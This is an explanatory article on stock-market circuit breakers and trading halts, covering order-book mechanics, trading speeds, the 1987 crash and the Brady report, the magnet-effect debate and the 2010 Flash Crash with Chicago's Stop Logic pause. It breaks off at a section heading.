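# Circuit breakers and trading halts as a response to machine-speed events

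## How fast markets trade and what a halt does

In finance, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or slows trading when the market reaches a pre-set limit, most often a fall in price. The result is usually a trading halt, a period in which nobody can trade a particular share or contract or, in the extreme case, anything on the market. People can also order a halt themselves. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. They added automatic pauses for single shares after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a plunge and rebound that took about twenty minutes. In a 2016 survey by the World Federation of Exchanges, 86 percent of the trading venues that replied used circuit breakers, according to *Mechanisms Used by Trading Venues to Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018), a report by IOSCO, the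 international association of securities regulators.

The argument for making halts automatic is that computers do most of the trading and can move a price a long way before any person has noticed. The list of waiting orders at the center of an electronic exchange helps explain how.

### The order book

For each share, the exchange keeps an order book, which lists the orders that have not yet been filled. Offers to buy are ranked from the highest price down and offers to sell from the lowest price up, with older orders first at equal prices. The highest buying price is the bid, the lowest selling price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The spread can be tiny for a heavily traded share. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) includes a snapshot of Microsoft's order book in which the bid and ask are seven-tenths of a cent apart.

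*Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, describes the basic kinds of order. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept and waits in the order book until someone agrees to trade on those terms. A market order sets no price and trades immediately against whatever orders are waiting. A stop-loss order becomes a market order only when the share falls to a price the investor chose beforehand.

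Suppose the buying side of a book looks like this, while the cheapest seller asks $50.02:

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 |
| $49.98 | 500 | 800 |
| $49.90 | 400 | 1,200 |
| $49.50 | 300 | 1,500 |
| $48.00 | 500 | 2,000 |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A market order to sell 200 shares trades entirely at $50.00 and leaves the bid unchanged. A market order to sell 2,000 shares trades against buy orders at prices down to $48.00. Each trade happens at the price of the waiting order, so the seller collects $98,800, an average of $49.40 a share, and the last trade is 4 percent below the first. The price fell without any news about the company, because the order was larger than the buying interest near the current price. If the seller had used a limit order at $49.90, 1,200 shares would have sold and the other 800 would be waiting on the selling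 side of the book.

An investor in this example owns 100 of the shares and has placed a stop-loss order at $49.00. The trade at $48.00 turns that into a market order, and the only buyer left is offering one cent. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that trading firms had posted such bids, called "stub quotes", as placeholders at prices they never expected the market to reach.

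Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. The book above is liquid for an order of 300 shares but very illiquid for one of 2,000. The book can also thin out in an instant, because traders can cancel waiting orders at any time.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found such jumps in the records of 100 heavily traded US shares. They counted 526 moves of more than 0.8 percent in one direction within 1.5 seconds in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 jumps came from American Airlines shares on a single day of frantic trading. The spread tended to widen before a jump began, and the largest price changes came with small trading volumes, so the group attributes the jumps mainly to thin liquidity. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single market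 order accounted for the largest part of the move in at least 60 percent of cases. As with the 2,000-share sale, this does not require programs to react to one another.

### Market makers, fast traders and index futures

Market makers are firms that supply the waiting orders. They post offers to buy and sell through the day and earn the spread between them. People did this job on the old trading floors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that by the late 2000s it had passed on most venues to high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Schapiro described firms that made more than a million trades a day, cancelled many of their orders shortly after sending them, and tried to end the day owning close to nothing. Estimates at the time often attributed half or more of US share trading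 to high-frequency traders.

The change matters for halts because many high-frequency traders, unlike some of the older market makers, have no duty to keep supplying orders in a falling market. Their programs look for patterns drawn from past trading, and a firm may well write its program to shut down when the market no longer fits those patterns. That is sensible for the firm, but for everyone else it means that buy orders can vanish from the order book in the time a computer needs to send a cancellation.

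Selling can also spread from one market to another. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index such as the Standard and Poor's 500, which covers about 500 large US companies. Someone who thinks the whole market is too expensive will often sell the future first, because one contract is quicker to sell than hundreds of separate shares. If the future falls before the shares do, other traders sell the shares, and share prices follow the future down. The main US index future trades in Chicago. A large enough move there starts a worldwide race to trade against out-of-date prices in every related asset, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. This normally keeps prices consistent, but it also means that if only shares were halted, the selling could continue in futures.

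### Machine time, human time and institutional time

Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. These included the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out, so they could see the losers of each race as well as the winner. They found about one race a minute for the largest shares. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

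Ten years later, the fastest reactions were shorter than that winning margin. In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp timed orders in futures on the Euro STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies, between January and August 2025. The quickest group used chips that can apply only very simple rules, such as selling when a price passes a set level. High-frequency traders with more elaborate software took several microseconds. For everyone else, the middle half of the measured times lay between 107 and 218 milliseconds. These times may understate how long people took to react, because the method matches each order to the most recent trade. A person who thought for ten seconds about an earlier trade would appear to have reacted much faster.

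Language models are slow by the standards of automated trading. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running such models, cites a simulated trading test in which a model with 14 billion parameters took about a second per decision, far longer than the simple hardware that holds the speed record takes.

| Who or what acts | What it does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trading chip, record speed (*Exstill*) | Turns market data into an order | 0.0139 microseconds |
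| Fastest traders in Euro STOXX 50 futures (Taibi and colleagues) | React to a trade | 0.08 to 0.33 microseconds |
| High-frequency traders, same market | React to a trade | 3.7 to 6.0 microseconds |
| Some exchanges' computers in 2010 (Schapiro) | Respond to an order | Under 1,000 microseconds |
| Language model in a simulation (*Exstill*) | Makes one trading decision | 0.71 to 1.30 seconds |
| Person on a trading floor (Schapiro) | Responds to an incoming order | Up to 10 to 20 seconds |
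| Exchange officials, 6 May 2010 (Schapiro) | Agree which trades to cancel | At least an hour |
| SEC and heads of six markets, May 2010 (Schapiro) | Agree the outline of new halts | Four days |
| SEC, 2010 (Schapiro) | Turns a proposal on order checks into a rule | About half a year expected |

A person needs perhaps a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on. Noticing that a price is wrong, guessing why and choosing a response takes seconds at best and usually much longer. If a high-frequency trader's 5 microseconds lasted one second, then on the same scale the floor trader's 10 seconds would last 23 days and the four days of May 2010 about 2,200 years.

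Even a fast computer outside the exchange can receive market data late. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of data from one index future at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond, but it sent out at most one packet of market data every 7.5 microseconds, and the delay grew about tenfold during bursts. A mechanism meant to stop trading during such a burst therefore has to be in the exchange's own system or in front of it.

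### Where an automatic stop can act

Automatic stops differ in how much of the market they affect and in how they restrict trading. Some slow it, some let it continue only within limits, and some stop it outright.

| Where it acts | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An order, before it reaches the market | Pre-trade limit | Bounds: blocks the order, and other trading continues |
| One firm | Kill switch | Stops that firm only |
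| One share | Limit-up/limit-down | Bounds the price, then stops trading if the price stays at the edge |
| One exchange | New York Stock Exchange "speed bump" of 2010; Stop Logic in Chicago | The speed bump slowed trading; Stop Logic stops it for seconds |
| The whole market | Market-wide halt | Stops all share trading |

A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on an order's size, price or cost. It is the only stop in the table that can block a mistaken order before it does any harm. As Schapiro pointed out, every check and filter in a trading program slows it down, which gives firms that compete over microseconds a reason to use few checks.

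A kill switch immediately cuts off a single firm, program or agent. A person usually has to trigger it, so it can be no faster than that person unless the firm or exchange also ties it to a limit on orders or losses. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no automatic stop on 1 August 2012, when its unintended trading lasted 45 minutes.

The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes limit-up/limit-down, the US rule for single shares. Exchanges set a price band around the share's average price over the preceding five minutes, extending 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below it for most shares. No trade may happen outside the band. If the price reaches the edge and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. In the example above, a 5 percent band around $50.00 would have its lower edge at $47.50. The 2,000-share sale would be unaffected, but the stop-loss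 order could not trade at one cent.

Some pauses apply to only one exchange. In 2010, when a stock's price fell by roughly 1 to 3 percent within 30 seconds, the New York Stock Exchange switched that stock from automatic trading to a manual auction while a market maker looked for more buyers. Other exchanges could still trade the stock at lower prices. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic function pauses trading in a futures contract for seconds when waiting orders would set off a cascade.

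Before 3:25 p.m., trading stops across the market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent below. A 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day. Futures exchanges halt too, so traders can't shift their selling there.

Which price moves trigger a halt depends partly on the comparison price. A market-wide halt uses the previous day's close, which stays fixed all day, so it responds to a large fall whether it took five minutes or five hours. A 6 percent drop does not trigger it, however sudden. Limit-up/limit-down uses a five-minute average that moves with the market, so it responds to sudden jumps but not to a long slide. IOSCO advises exchanges to set the width of their limits to suit each product's normal price movements, because limits that are too tight cause false trips, which are automatic stops when nothing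 harmful is happening.

IOSCO also distinguishes stops that reject an order in advance from halts that react to a price move. By the time a halt begins, somebody has already traded at the bad price. Exchanges may cancel such trades, but people have to decide to do so, and cancelling can hurt a buyer who stepped in when nobody else would.

### What a halt is for

One purpose of a halt is to stop damage at once. The dangers IOSCO lists are mistaken orders, large aggressive orders that use up the orders waiting in the market, and feedback loops in which a fall in price sets off more selling. In any of these situations, a trading program keeps following its code whatever the result. Stopping it limits the loss even if nobody yet understands the cause.

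The other purpose is to give people time to think and to bring in new orders. Schapiro argued that people can assess and respond to highly unusual events in a way that pre-coded programs cannot, and that a pause should last long enough for traders to judge the market or check their algorithms. A halt stops trades, but traders can generally still add, change and cancel orders. Trading then usually restarts with an auction, which matches as many orders as it can at a single price. In the example, a pause after the trade at $48.00 would let buyers return near $50.00 before the stop-loss order traded. If bad news had caused the selling, buyers might stay away. The pause would then only delay the fall, and owners who needed cash could not sell in the meantime.

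The two purposes of a halt require pauses of different lengths. A few seconds may be enough to break a chain of automatic orders. Bringing in buyers takes minutes at least, because hardly anyone can form a view of a company and find the money to buy its shares in a few seconds. It also requires someone to be at their desk and willing to buy.

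## The first market-wide halts and the dispute over their effects, 1987 to 2009

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8 percent. The US had no rule at the time for halting the whole market. President Reagan gave a task force chaired by Nicholas Brady 60 days to explain the crash. Its report, usually called the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), reconstructs the crash from trading records and argues for halts planned in advance.

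### What happened in October 1987

Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a pension fund or other large investor limits its losses by selling index futures by formula as the market falls, even if the price has become a bargain. The Task Force estimated that such formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion within a few days. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion in futures and $1.7 billion in shares. They sold at human speed. One institution sold its shares in 13 batches of almost $100 million each between about 10:30 a.m. and 2 p.m.

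The New York Stock Exchange's DOT system sent many orders electronically to the trading floor, where people filled them. On the Monday, firms entered orders for 396 million shares, and the printers at some trading posts could not keep up. A market order could therefore trade at a price very different from the one its sender had seen. After about 2 p.m., the delays also drove away index arbitrageurs, who buy futures and sell shares when futures are cheaper, and do the reverse when futures are more expensive. Futures then fell far below share prices, which discouraged potential share buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

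Reports that the exchange might close may have deepened the fall. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950 between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m., and the last 100 points came after those reports began to circulate. Portfolio insurers were also selling heavily during this period, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the reports contributed.

On Tuesday prices rose at the opening and then collapsed again. Index futures in Chicago fell 27 percent between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended them, partly because of a rumor that the New York Stock Exchange was about to close. New York stayed open, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures reopened just after 1 p.m., the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The Task Force thought the suspension had helped by cutting off the portfolio insurers and removing the alarming futures price from view,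 but any benefit ended at about the time futures reopened. The lasting recovery began around 2 p.m., as large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares.

Some stops that day were automatic, though nobody had designed them for a crash. Systems that filled small orders in Nasdaq shares switched off whenever the quoted ask was no higher than the bid, to protect market makers from losses. For the 50 leading Nasdaq shares, they were off 43 percent of the time on Monday and 53 percent on Tuesday. Orders from small investors piled up, and some traded in batches when the systems came back on.

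People noticed the 1987 crash within minutes, without needing a computer, and had hours to act. Understanding it took much longer, because the stock exchanges had no system that showed which customers were selling. The Task Force delivered its explanation on 8 January 1988, more than eleven weeks after the crash.

### The Brady report's case for a halt

The Task Force expected three benefits from a planned halt. The first was that a pause would give everyone time to settle up and check that the others could pay. Two New York investment banks had waited until late on Tuesday afternoon for about $1.5 billion from the Chicago exchange's clearinghouse, which collects payments from losing traders and passes them to winning ones. Rumors that the clearinghouse might fail kept some buyers away.

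A pause would also let exchanges publish how far sell orders outnumbered buy orders, in the hope of attracting investors who thought the shares were cheap.

The remaining benefit would come before any halt. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could always sell, which the Task Force called an illusion of liquidity. A rule, known in advance, that the market would close after a large fall would make it harder to base a strategy on selling throughout the decline.

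The Task Force acknowledged that a halt can trap investors and disrupt their hedging, but argued that a violent market stops anyway, through jammed telephones, overloaded systems and improvised suspensions. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also insisted that shares, futures and options stop together, because the crash had shown them to be one market. Stopping a faulty program before it can do more damage later became a main reason for halts, but it was not one of the Task Force's aims.

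### Thresholds that went out of date

In March 1988 the White House gave a Working Group 60 days to make its first report. The group brought together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It proposed two thresholds, measured in Dow points, and the exchanges adopted them that October.

| Rule from | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
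| October 1988 | 250 points: 1 hour | 400 points: 2 hours | None |
| July 1996 | 250 points: 30 minutes | 400 points: 1 hour | None |
| Early 1997 | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: 1 hour | None |
| April 1998 | 10 percent: up to 1 hour | 20 percent: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30 percent: the rest of the day |

In 1988 the halt thresholds of 250 and 400 points represented falls of about 12 and 19 percent. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that they represented falls of only 4.5 and 7 percent. The Working Group had expected quarterly reviews, but the thresholds did not change for more than eight years. The exchanges raised them in 1997, after repeated urging from the SEC and CFTC.

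Smaller restrictions were often triggered unnecessarily, though with fairly little harm, because nobody updated their thresholds. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) reviewed a New York Stock Exchange rule that restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points. That was about 2.5 percent when the exchange proposed the rule but less than 1 percent by 1997, so the restriction went from applying once or twice a month to more than once a day on average. Another rule held back computerized orders for five minutes after a fall in index futures. It did so 37 times in 1997 alone, but it had never revealed an imbalance large enough to justify halting trading in a stock.

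### Why a pause might bring buyers back

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, two economists on the Brady report's staff, later turned part of its argument into a theory in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). Traders have to send orders before knowing everything that will determine the price. This hardly matters in a quiet market, but when a huge volume of selling arrives, a buyer who sends a market order may have little idea what price they will pay. Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. A limit order caps the buyer's price, but it may never trade, or may trade only because another wave of selling has arrived.

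Uncertainty about the price at which an order will trade can sharply reduce how much investors buy. A textbook rule for cautious investors is to buy in proportion to the expected gain divided by the variance of the result, which is the square of its typical error. Suppose a buyer thinks a share is worth $50, give or take $3. If the buyer is certain to get it at $46, the purchase is proportional to 4 ÷ 9. If the order may trade at $46 give or take $4, the variance rises to 9 + 16 and the purchase is proportional to 4 ÷ 25. That is 64 percent less, even though the buyer thinks the share is just as cheap. When buyers cut back, the price falls further and becomes harder to predict, so others hold back too.

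A pause can interrupt this, because the published imbalance and the reopening auction give buyers a much better idea of what they will pay. Subrahmanyam's review for the UK government, *Stock market circuit breakers*, adds that a pause also gives traders who have borrowed to buy shares time to find cash before their brokers sell the shares.

The theory holds only if some buyers have money and are holding back solely because they cannot predict the price they would pay. Faster computers do not remove that uncertainty, since waiting orders can still disappear before a new one arrives.

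### Why a pause might speed up the fall

The best-known argument against halts is the magnet effect, which Subrahmanyam (1994) describes in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. An investor with a large holding normally does best to sell it gradually, because small sales move the price less. The prospect of a halt gives that investor a reason to sell immediately, before trading stops. If many investors do so, the price falls faster towards the threshold, making a halt more likely.

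Suppose trading halts when an index fund falls from $100 to $90, and the fund is now at $90.90, one percent above the threshold. A manager wants to sell a large holding within the hour. Selling it all now would push the price down, costing an average of 27 cents a share. Selling gradually would cost only 9 cents a share, but a halt might come first. The manager expects that, in that case, half the holding would still be unsold and would fetch $3.60 a share less after the halt, an average loss of $1.80 a share across the whole holding.

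| Situation | Chance of a halt within the hour | Cost of selling now | Expected cost of selling gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at $97 | 1 percent | 27 cents | 9 + 1.8 = about 11 cents |
| Price at $90.90 | 30 percent | 27 cents | 9 + 54 = 63 cents |

The manager sells gradually at $97 and all at once at $90.90, switching when the chance of a halt passes 10 percent. The sale pushes the price closer to $90, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else and may lead the next manager to sell.

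The result depends heavily on the $3.60. If the manager expects buyers to return during the pause, so that the unsold shares lose only 20 cents, selling gradually at $90.90 costs 12 cents and there is no reason to rush. Greenwald and Stein's argument for a pause and Subrahmanyam's magnet effect can therefore both hold, for different halts. A short pause that reopens at a fair price should attract little early selling, while a closure for the rest of the day should attract a lot. A program could make this calculation thousands of times a second if written to do so. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, later found the same rush in a fuller model.

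Subrahmanyam also found that traders would move to a smaller, less liquid market to avoid a halt in the main one. He later argued that officials could time a halt better than a fixed rule could because they can consider more information, which is plausible if they have time to do so.

### Early tests

Researchers at first had no market-wide halts to study, because the original thresholds never triggered one. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, studied halts in individual shares instead. Exchange officials could halt trading in a share when important news was due or when orders were badly out of balance. The study compared these halts with "pseudohalts", periods when the same share kept trading, matched to the real halts by time of day, length and size of price move.

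On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day. News coverage explained only part of the difference.

This is good evidence that halts did not calm these shares. It is weaker evidence that halts made them more turbulent, since officials presumably halted a share when they saw something unusual, and a comparison period with a matching price move may not have had equally important news. The evidence has little bearing on machine-speed trading because people ordered the halts and the main comparison covers a full day of trading. It cannot show whether a five-second automatic pause would interrupt a chain of computer orders.

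Other field studies had mixed results. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993), in *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, found that halts in Tel Aviv during the 1987 crash reduced the initial loss and the next morning's order imbalance but did not affect where prices ended up. On 13 October 1989, index futures in Chicago hit their limits on price falls while New York shares kept trading. According to Subrahmanyam's review, one study found that trading moved to New York, as the Brady report would have predicted, and another found some sign of a magnet effect. Ackert's review for the UK Government Office for Science, *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, cites studies that found no magnet effect in Spanish shares or Japanese index futures and one that found it in Taiwan.

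None of these studies could rerun a crash without the halt, but researchers can do that in a laboratory. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999, published in a journal in 2001), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman set up nine small markets with eight traders each, almost all of them master's students at Georgia Tech. The traders called out offers for certificates that paid random dividends, and took home about $30 on average. Trading periods lasted up to three minutes. In some periods, two of the eight traders had private information about the dividends.

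Three markets had no halts. In three others, a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market for the rest of the period. The experimenter drew a card to decide whether trading would halt, with a 50 percent chance after a move of 5 to 10 percent and a 90 percent chance after a larger move.

Once the traders had some practice, prices strayed from the certificates' expected value by about the same amount in all three kinds of market. The size of the gap depended instead on whether some traders knew more than others. The threat of closure did affect the pace of trading, which was about 2.6 trades a minute, against about 1.9 in the other markets. That measure exaggerates the difference, because a period that closes after two quick trades counts as very busy. Dividing total trades by total open time gives about 1.9 a minute with closures and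 1.8 in the other markets. Ackert and colleagues report that their conclusion still held when they counted only trades made before the first interruption.

The traders' explanations support it. Several who faced a possible market closure said they had rushed, and one wrote that the possibility "made me aggressive". None of those who faced 30-second pauses said they had rushed, and some found the pauses useful for thinking.

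The experiment therefore supports the idea that people rush to trade before a closure but not before a short pause. It provides less evidence about computers. These traders made roughly one trade every half-minute, so they missed about one trade during a 30-second pause. No programs were reacting to each other, and nobody could withdraw hundreds of orders in an instant.

### 27 October 1997

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on only one day before 2010, 27 October 1997. The Dow came within seven points of the first threshold at 1:59 p.m., recovered about 70 points, then fell again and reached the threshold at 2:36. Trading stopped for 30 minutes and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points for the day, which triggered a second halt. That halt was meant to last an hour, but only half an hour of trading remained, so the market closed early. The Dow ended the day down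 7.2 percent and rose 4.7 percent the next day.

The Working Group staff compared that day with 23 October, when prices also fell, but by less. The effective spread in this table measures what traders paid to trade, accounting for orders filled inside the quoted spread.

| Period on 27 October | Fall in S&P 500 shares per minute | Effective spread | Effective spread on 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
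| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01 percent | 10.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03 percent | 12.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10 percent | 18.1 cents | 9.7 cents |

The staff saw no clear magnet effect before the first halt. Before the second, which threatened to end trading for the day, prices fell more than three times as fast and trading became more expensive. That fits the calculation in the example above, but one afternoon is too little evidence to establish whether halts have a magnet effect. Volatility was already high, and the fall slowed just before 3:30, when a magnet effect should have been strongest.

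The first halt also seems to have achieved very little. Orders were flowing normally, firms were not short of cash, and most traders waited. Half of the S&P 500 shares on the New York Stock Exchange were trading again within two minutes of the reopening, compared with six minutes on the morning of 23 October. The staff judged the halt unnecessary because the Dow had fallen by at least 4.5 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945.

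Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, found a harmful effect that lasted into the next day. Traders were slow to put their waiting orders back into the electronic order book, especially for heavily traded shares, and preferred to deal through people on the trading floor. According to Ackert's review, the two researchers warned that markets relying on electronic order books could lose liquidity severely in turbulent times. Of all the early findings, this one bears most directly on the fast markets that followed, which often had no trading floor.

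In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which they converted into points each quarter. A 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. would no longer stop trading, a change meant to avoid another early close. Even the financial crisis of 2008 did not trigger the new rule. That rule was still in force at the start of 2010, and US markets still had no automatic halts for single shares.

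## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell for most of the day, largely because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. The Dow was down about 2.5 percent at 2:30 p.m. and 9.16 percent at 2:47 p.m. By 3 p.m. it had recovered more than half of that loss.

Staff of the CFTC and the SEC reconstructed the afternoon from trading records. The agencies published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash and finished a full report in September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the full report's summary.

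### The afternoon by the clock

The regulators' account begins in Chicago with the E-mini, the main future on the S&P 500, which trades only electronically. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The market was already thin, because waiting buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, though many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The seller used an automatic program that aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or duration, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least this large, partly by hand and partly with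 programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

Gensler (2010), then chair of the CFTC, explained the reasoning behind such programs in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking*. He noted that heavy trading usually means many people are willing to trade, so selling a small, fixed share of the volume should barely move the price. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 1,800. If 100,000 trade because prices are collapsing, the target is 9,000. Volume between 2:30 and 3 p.m. was ten times its usual level for that time of day. At the usual volume, the same program would have needed about three and a half hours to finish.

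High-frequency traders probably bought the first E-mini contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, close to their usual maximum, and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs were also buying E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares and trades like a share. That spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

Other buyers were scarce, so the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 percent rule, that trading alone could have raised the program's sales target by up to 2,400 contracts.

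| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders reduce their holdings; the E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:42 | The Dow stands at 10,446 |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts among themselves; the E-mini falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | Stop Logic pauses the E-mini at 1,056 points |
| 2:45:33 | The E-mini reopens at 1,056.75 |
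| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low of 9,873, down 573 points in five minutes |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture, a large consulting company, trades at one cent a share |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 2:57:08 | Sotheby's, the auction house, trades at almost $100,000 a share |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price at 2:32 |

The Dow began to recover at 2:47 and, according to Schapiro, regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. All 30 of its stocks reached their lows after the E-mini did, 27 of them after the E-mini had reopened. Kraft, the last to reach its low, was still falling almost two and a half minutes later.

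### What set off Stop Logic

The exchange designed Stop Logic for cases in which one stop-loss order pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. Its computer checks whether the latest price would trigger a series of stop-loss orders, and whether filling them would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction, or about half a percent. If so, the exchange pauses the contract for five seconds. A fast fall alone does not set off Stop Logic. The E-mini had dropped more than 40 points in the five minutes before the pause without triggering it.

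*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010) describes the last half-second before the pause. Donohue was chief executive of CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so he had an interest in showing that the exchange's systems worked.

| E-mini price | What moved it |
|---|---|
| From just under 1,070 to 1,062 | Sell orders from several traders |
| From 1,062 to 1,060.25 | A stop-loss order for 150 contracts |
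| From 1,060.25 to 1,059 | More stop-loss orders, triggered by that fall |
| From 1,059 to 1,056 | Another stop-loss order for 150 contracts |
| Below 1,056 | Further stop-loss orders were waiting, and Stop Logic paused trading |

Sales of only about 400 contracts pushed the price down the last 6 points in five milliseconds. For a fraction of a millisecond, the gap between the best bid and the best ask was 26 times its usual size. No person could have decided to stop trading in that time, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom later said of the crash when writing about AI.

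The exchange's other automatic checks did not stop the selling. One rejected any order for more than 2,000 E-minis, but the sell program sent its orders in small pieces. Another rejected orders priced far from the market, but the program's orders were priced normally. A third gave every stop-loss order a floor 3 points below its trigger price. This prevented trades at a cent, but a 3-point fall was still enough to trigger the next stop-loss order. These checks applied to each order separately, but the danger came from many acceptable orders arriving together.

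As in most halts, traders could still enter and change orders during the pause, though not market orders. The exchange then ran the same kind of auction that opens trading each morning. If the auction price had been more than 6 points from the last trade, the pause would have lasted another five seconds. It was not, so 1,753 contracts traded at 1,056.75, and the price rose about 40 points in the next three minutes.

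### Whether the pause caused the recovery

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The timing fits, since the last trade before the pause was the lowest of the day. In their full report, the regulators also cited the episode as evidence that a pause can give traders time to reassess and programs time to reset.

The case that the pause helped is strongest for the few seconds around it. More stop-loss orders were waiting below 1,056, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the whole book. Sales of 400 contracts had just pushed the price down 6 points, so the next few orders would very likely have pushed it lower. The pause stopped this sequence, and the auction let the remaining sellers trade with new buyers at a single price.

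The pause is less clearly responsible for the rally that followed. Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, and three co-authors, including Kyle, had records showing which account made each trade. Their slides for *The Flash Crash* show that prices held steady for 25 seconds after trading reopened, until investors who were buying to hold began to push them up at about 2:46. By 3:08 those investors had bought about 110,000 more contracts than they had sold, worth roughly $6 billion. Five seconds without trading cannot have created that much demand. The pause may have allowed some of it to arrive sooner, or the buyers may have come because the S&P 500 was suddenly 5 percent cheaper.

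SPY is a rough comparison for the E-mini because it tracks the same index but had no equivalent of Stop Logic. According to Donohue, it began to recover at almost the same moment as the E-mini. The pause may have helped SPY too, by interrupting the arbitrageurs who had been buying futures and selling the fund. Both may instead have recovered because buyers thought the whole market had become cheap, in which case the E-mini might have recovered without a pause. The two prices normally move together, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

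The design of Stop Logic also makes pauses look effective. It pauses trading just after a burst of stop-loss orders has pushed the price below the level at which people were buying a moment earlier, when some rebound is likely even without a pause.

A better test would compare many pauses with similar falls that had none. The CFTC and SEC listed 29 such pauses in share-index futures between 2007 and 6 May 2010. Eighteen came in 2008, several of them during that autumn's financial crisis, and 14 of the 29 were in the E-mini. About two-thirds happened outside the stock market's regular hours, when fewer people trade. The list gives dates and times but not later prices, so it cannot show how often prices recovered. The stock market kept falling for months after the autumn of 2008, and a pause of a few seconds evidently does little to stop selling that has a lasting cause.

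The pause also had side effects. CFTC staff learned from interviews that some of the most active traders stopped trading within seconds of it and returned only later. The gap between bid and ask had been at its minimum until about 2:45 and did not return to that level until 2:50:40. Kirilenko and colleagues ended their slides by asking how the pause had worked and whether it had restarted the clocks in trading programs.

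The evidence therefore indicates that Stop Logic interrupted a chain of orders that was about to push the price lower, and that trading resumed in good order. Nobody can tell from one afternoon how far the price would otherwise have fallen, or for how long.

### The stops that failed or did harm

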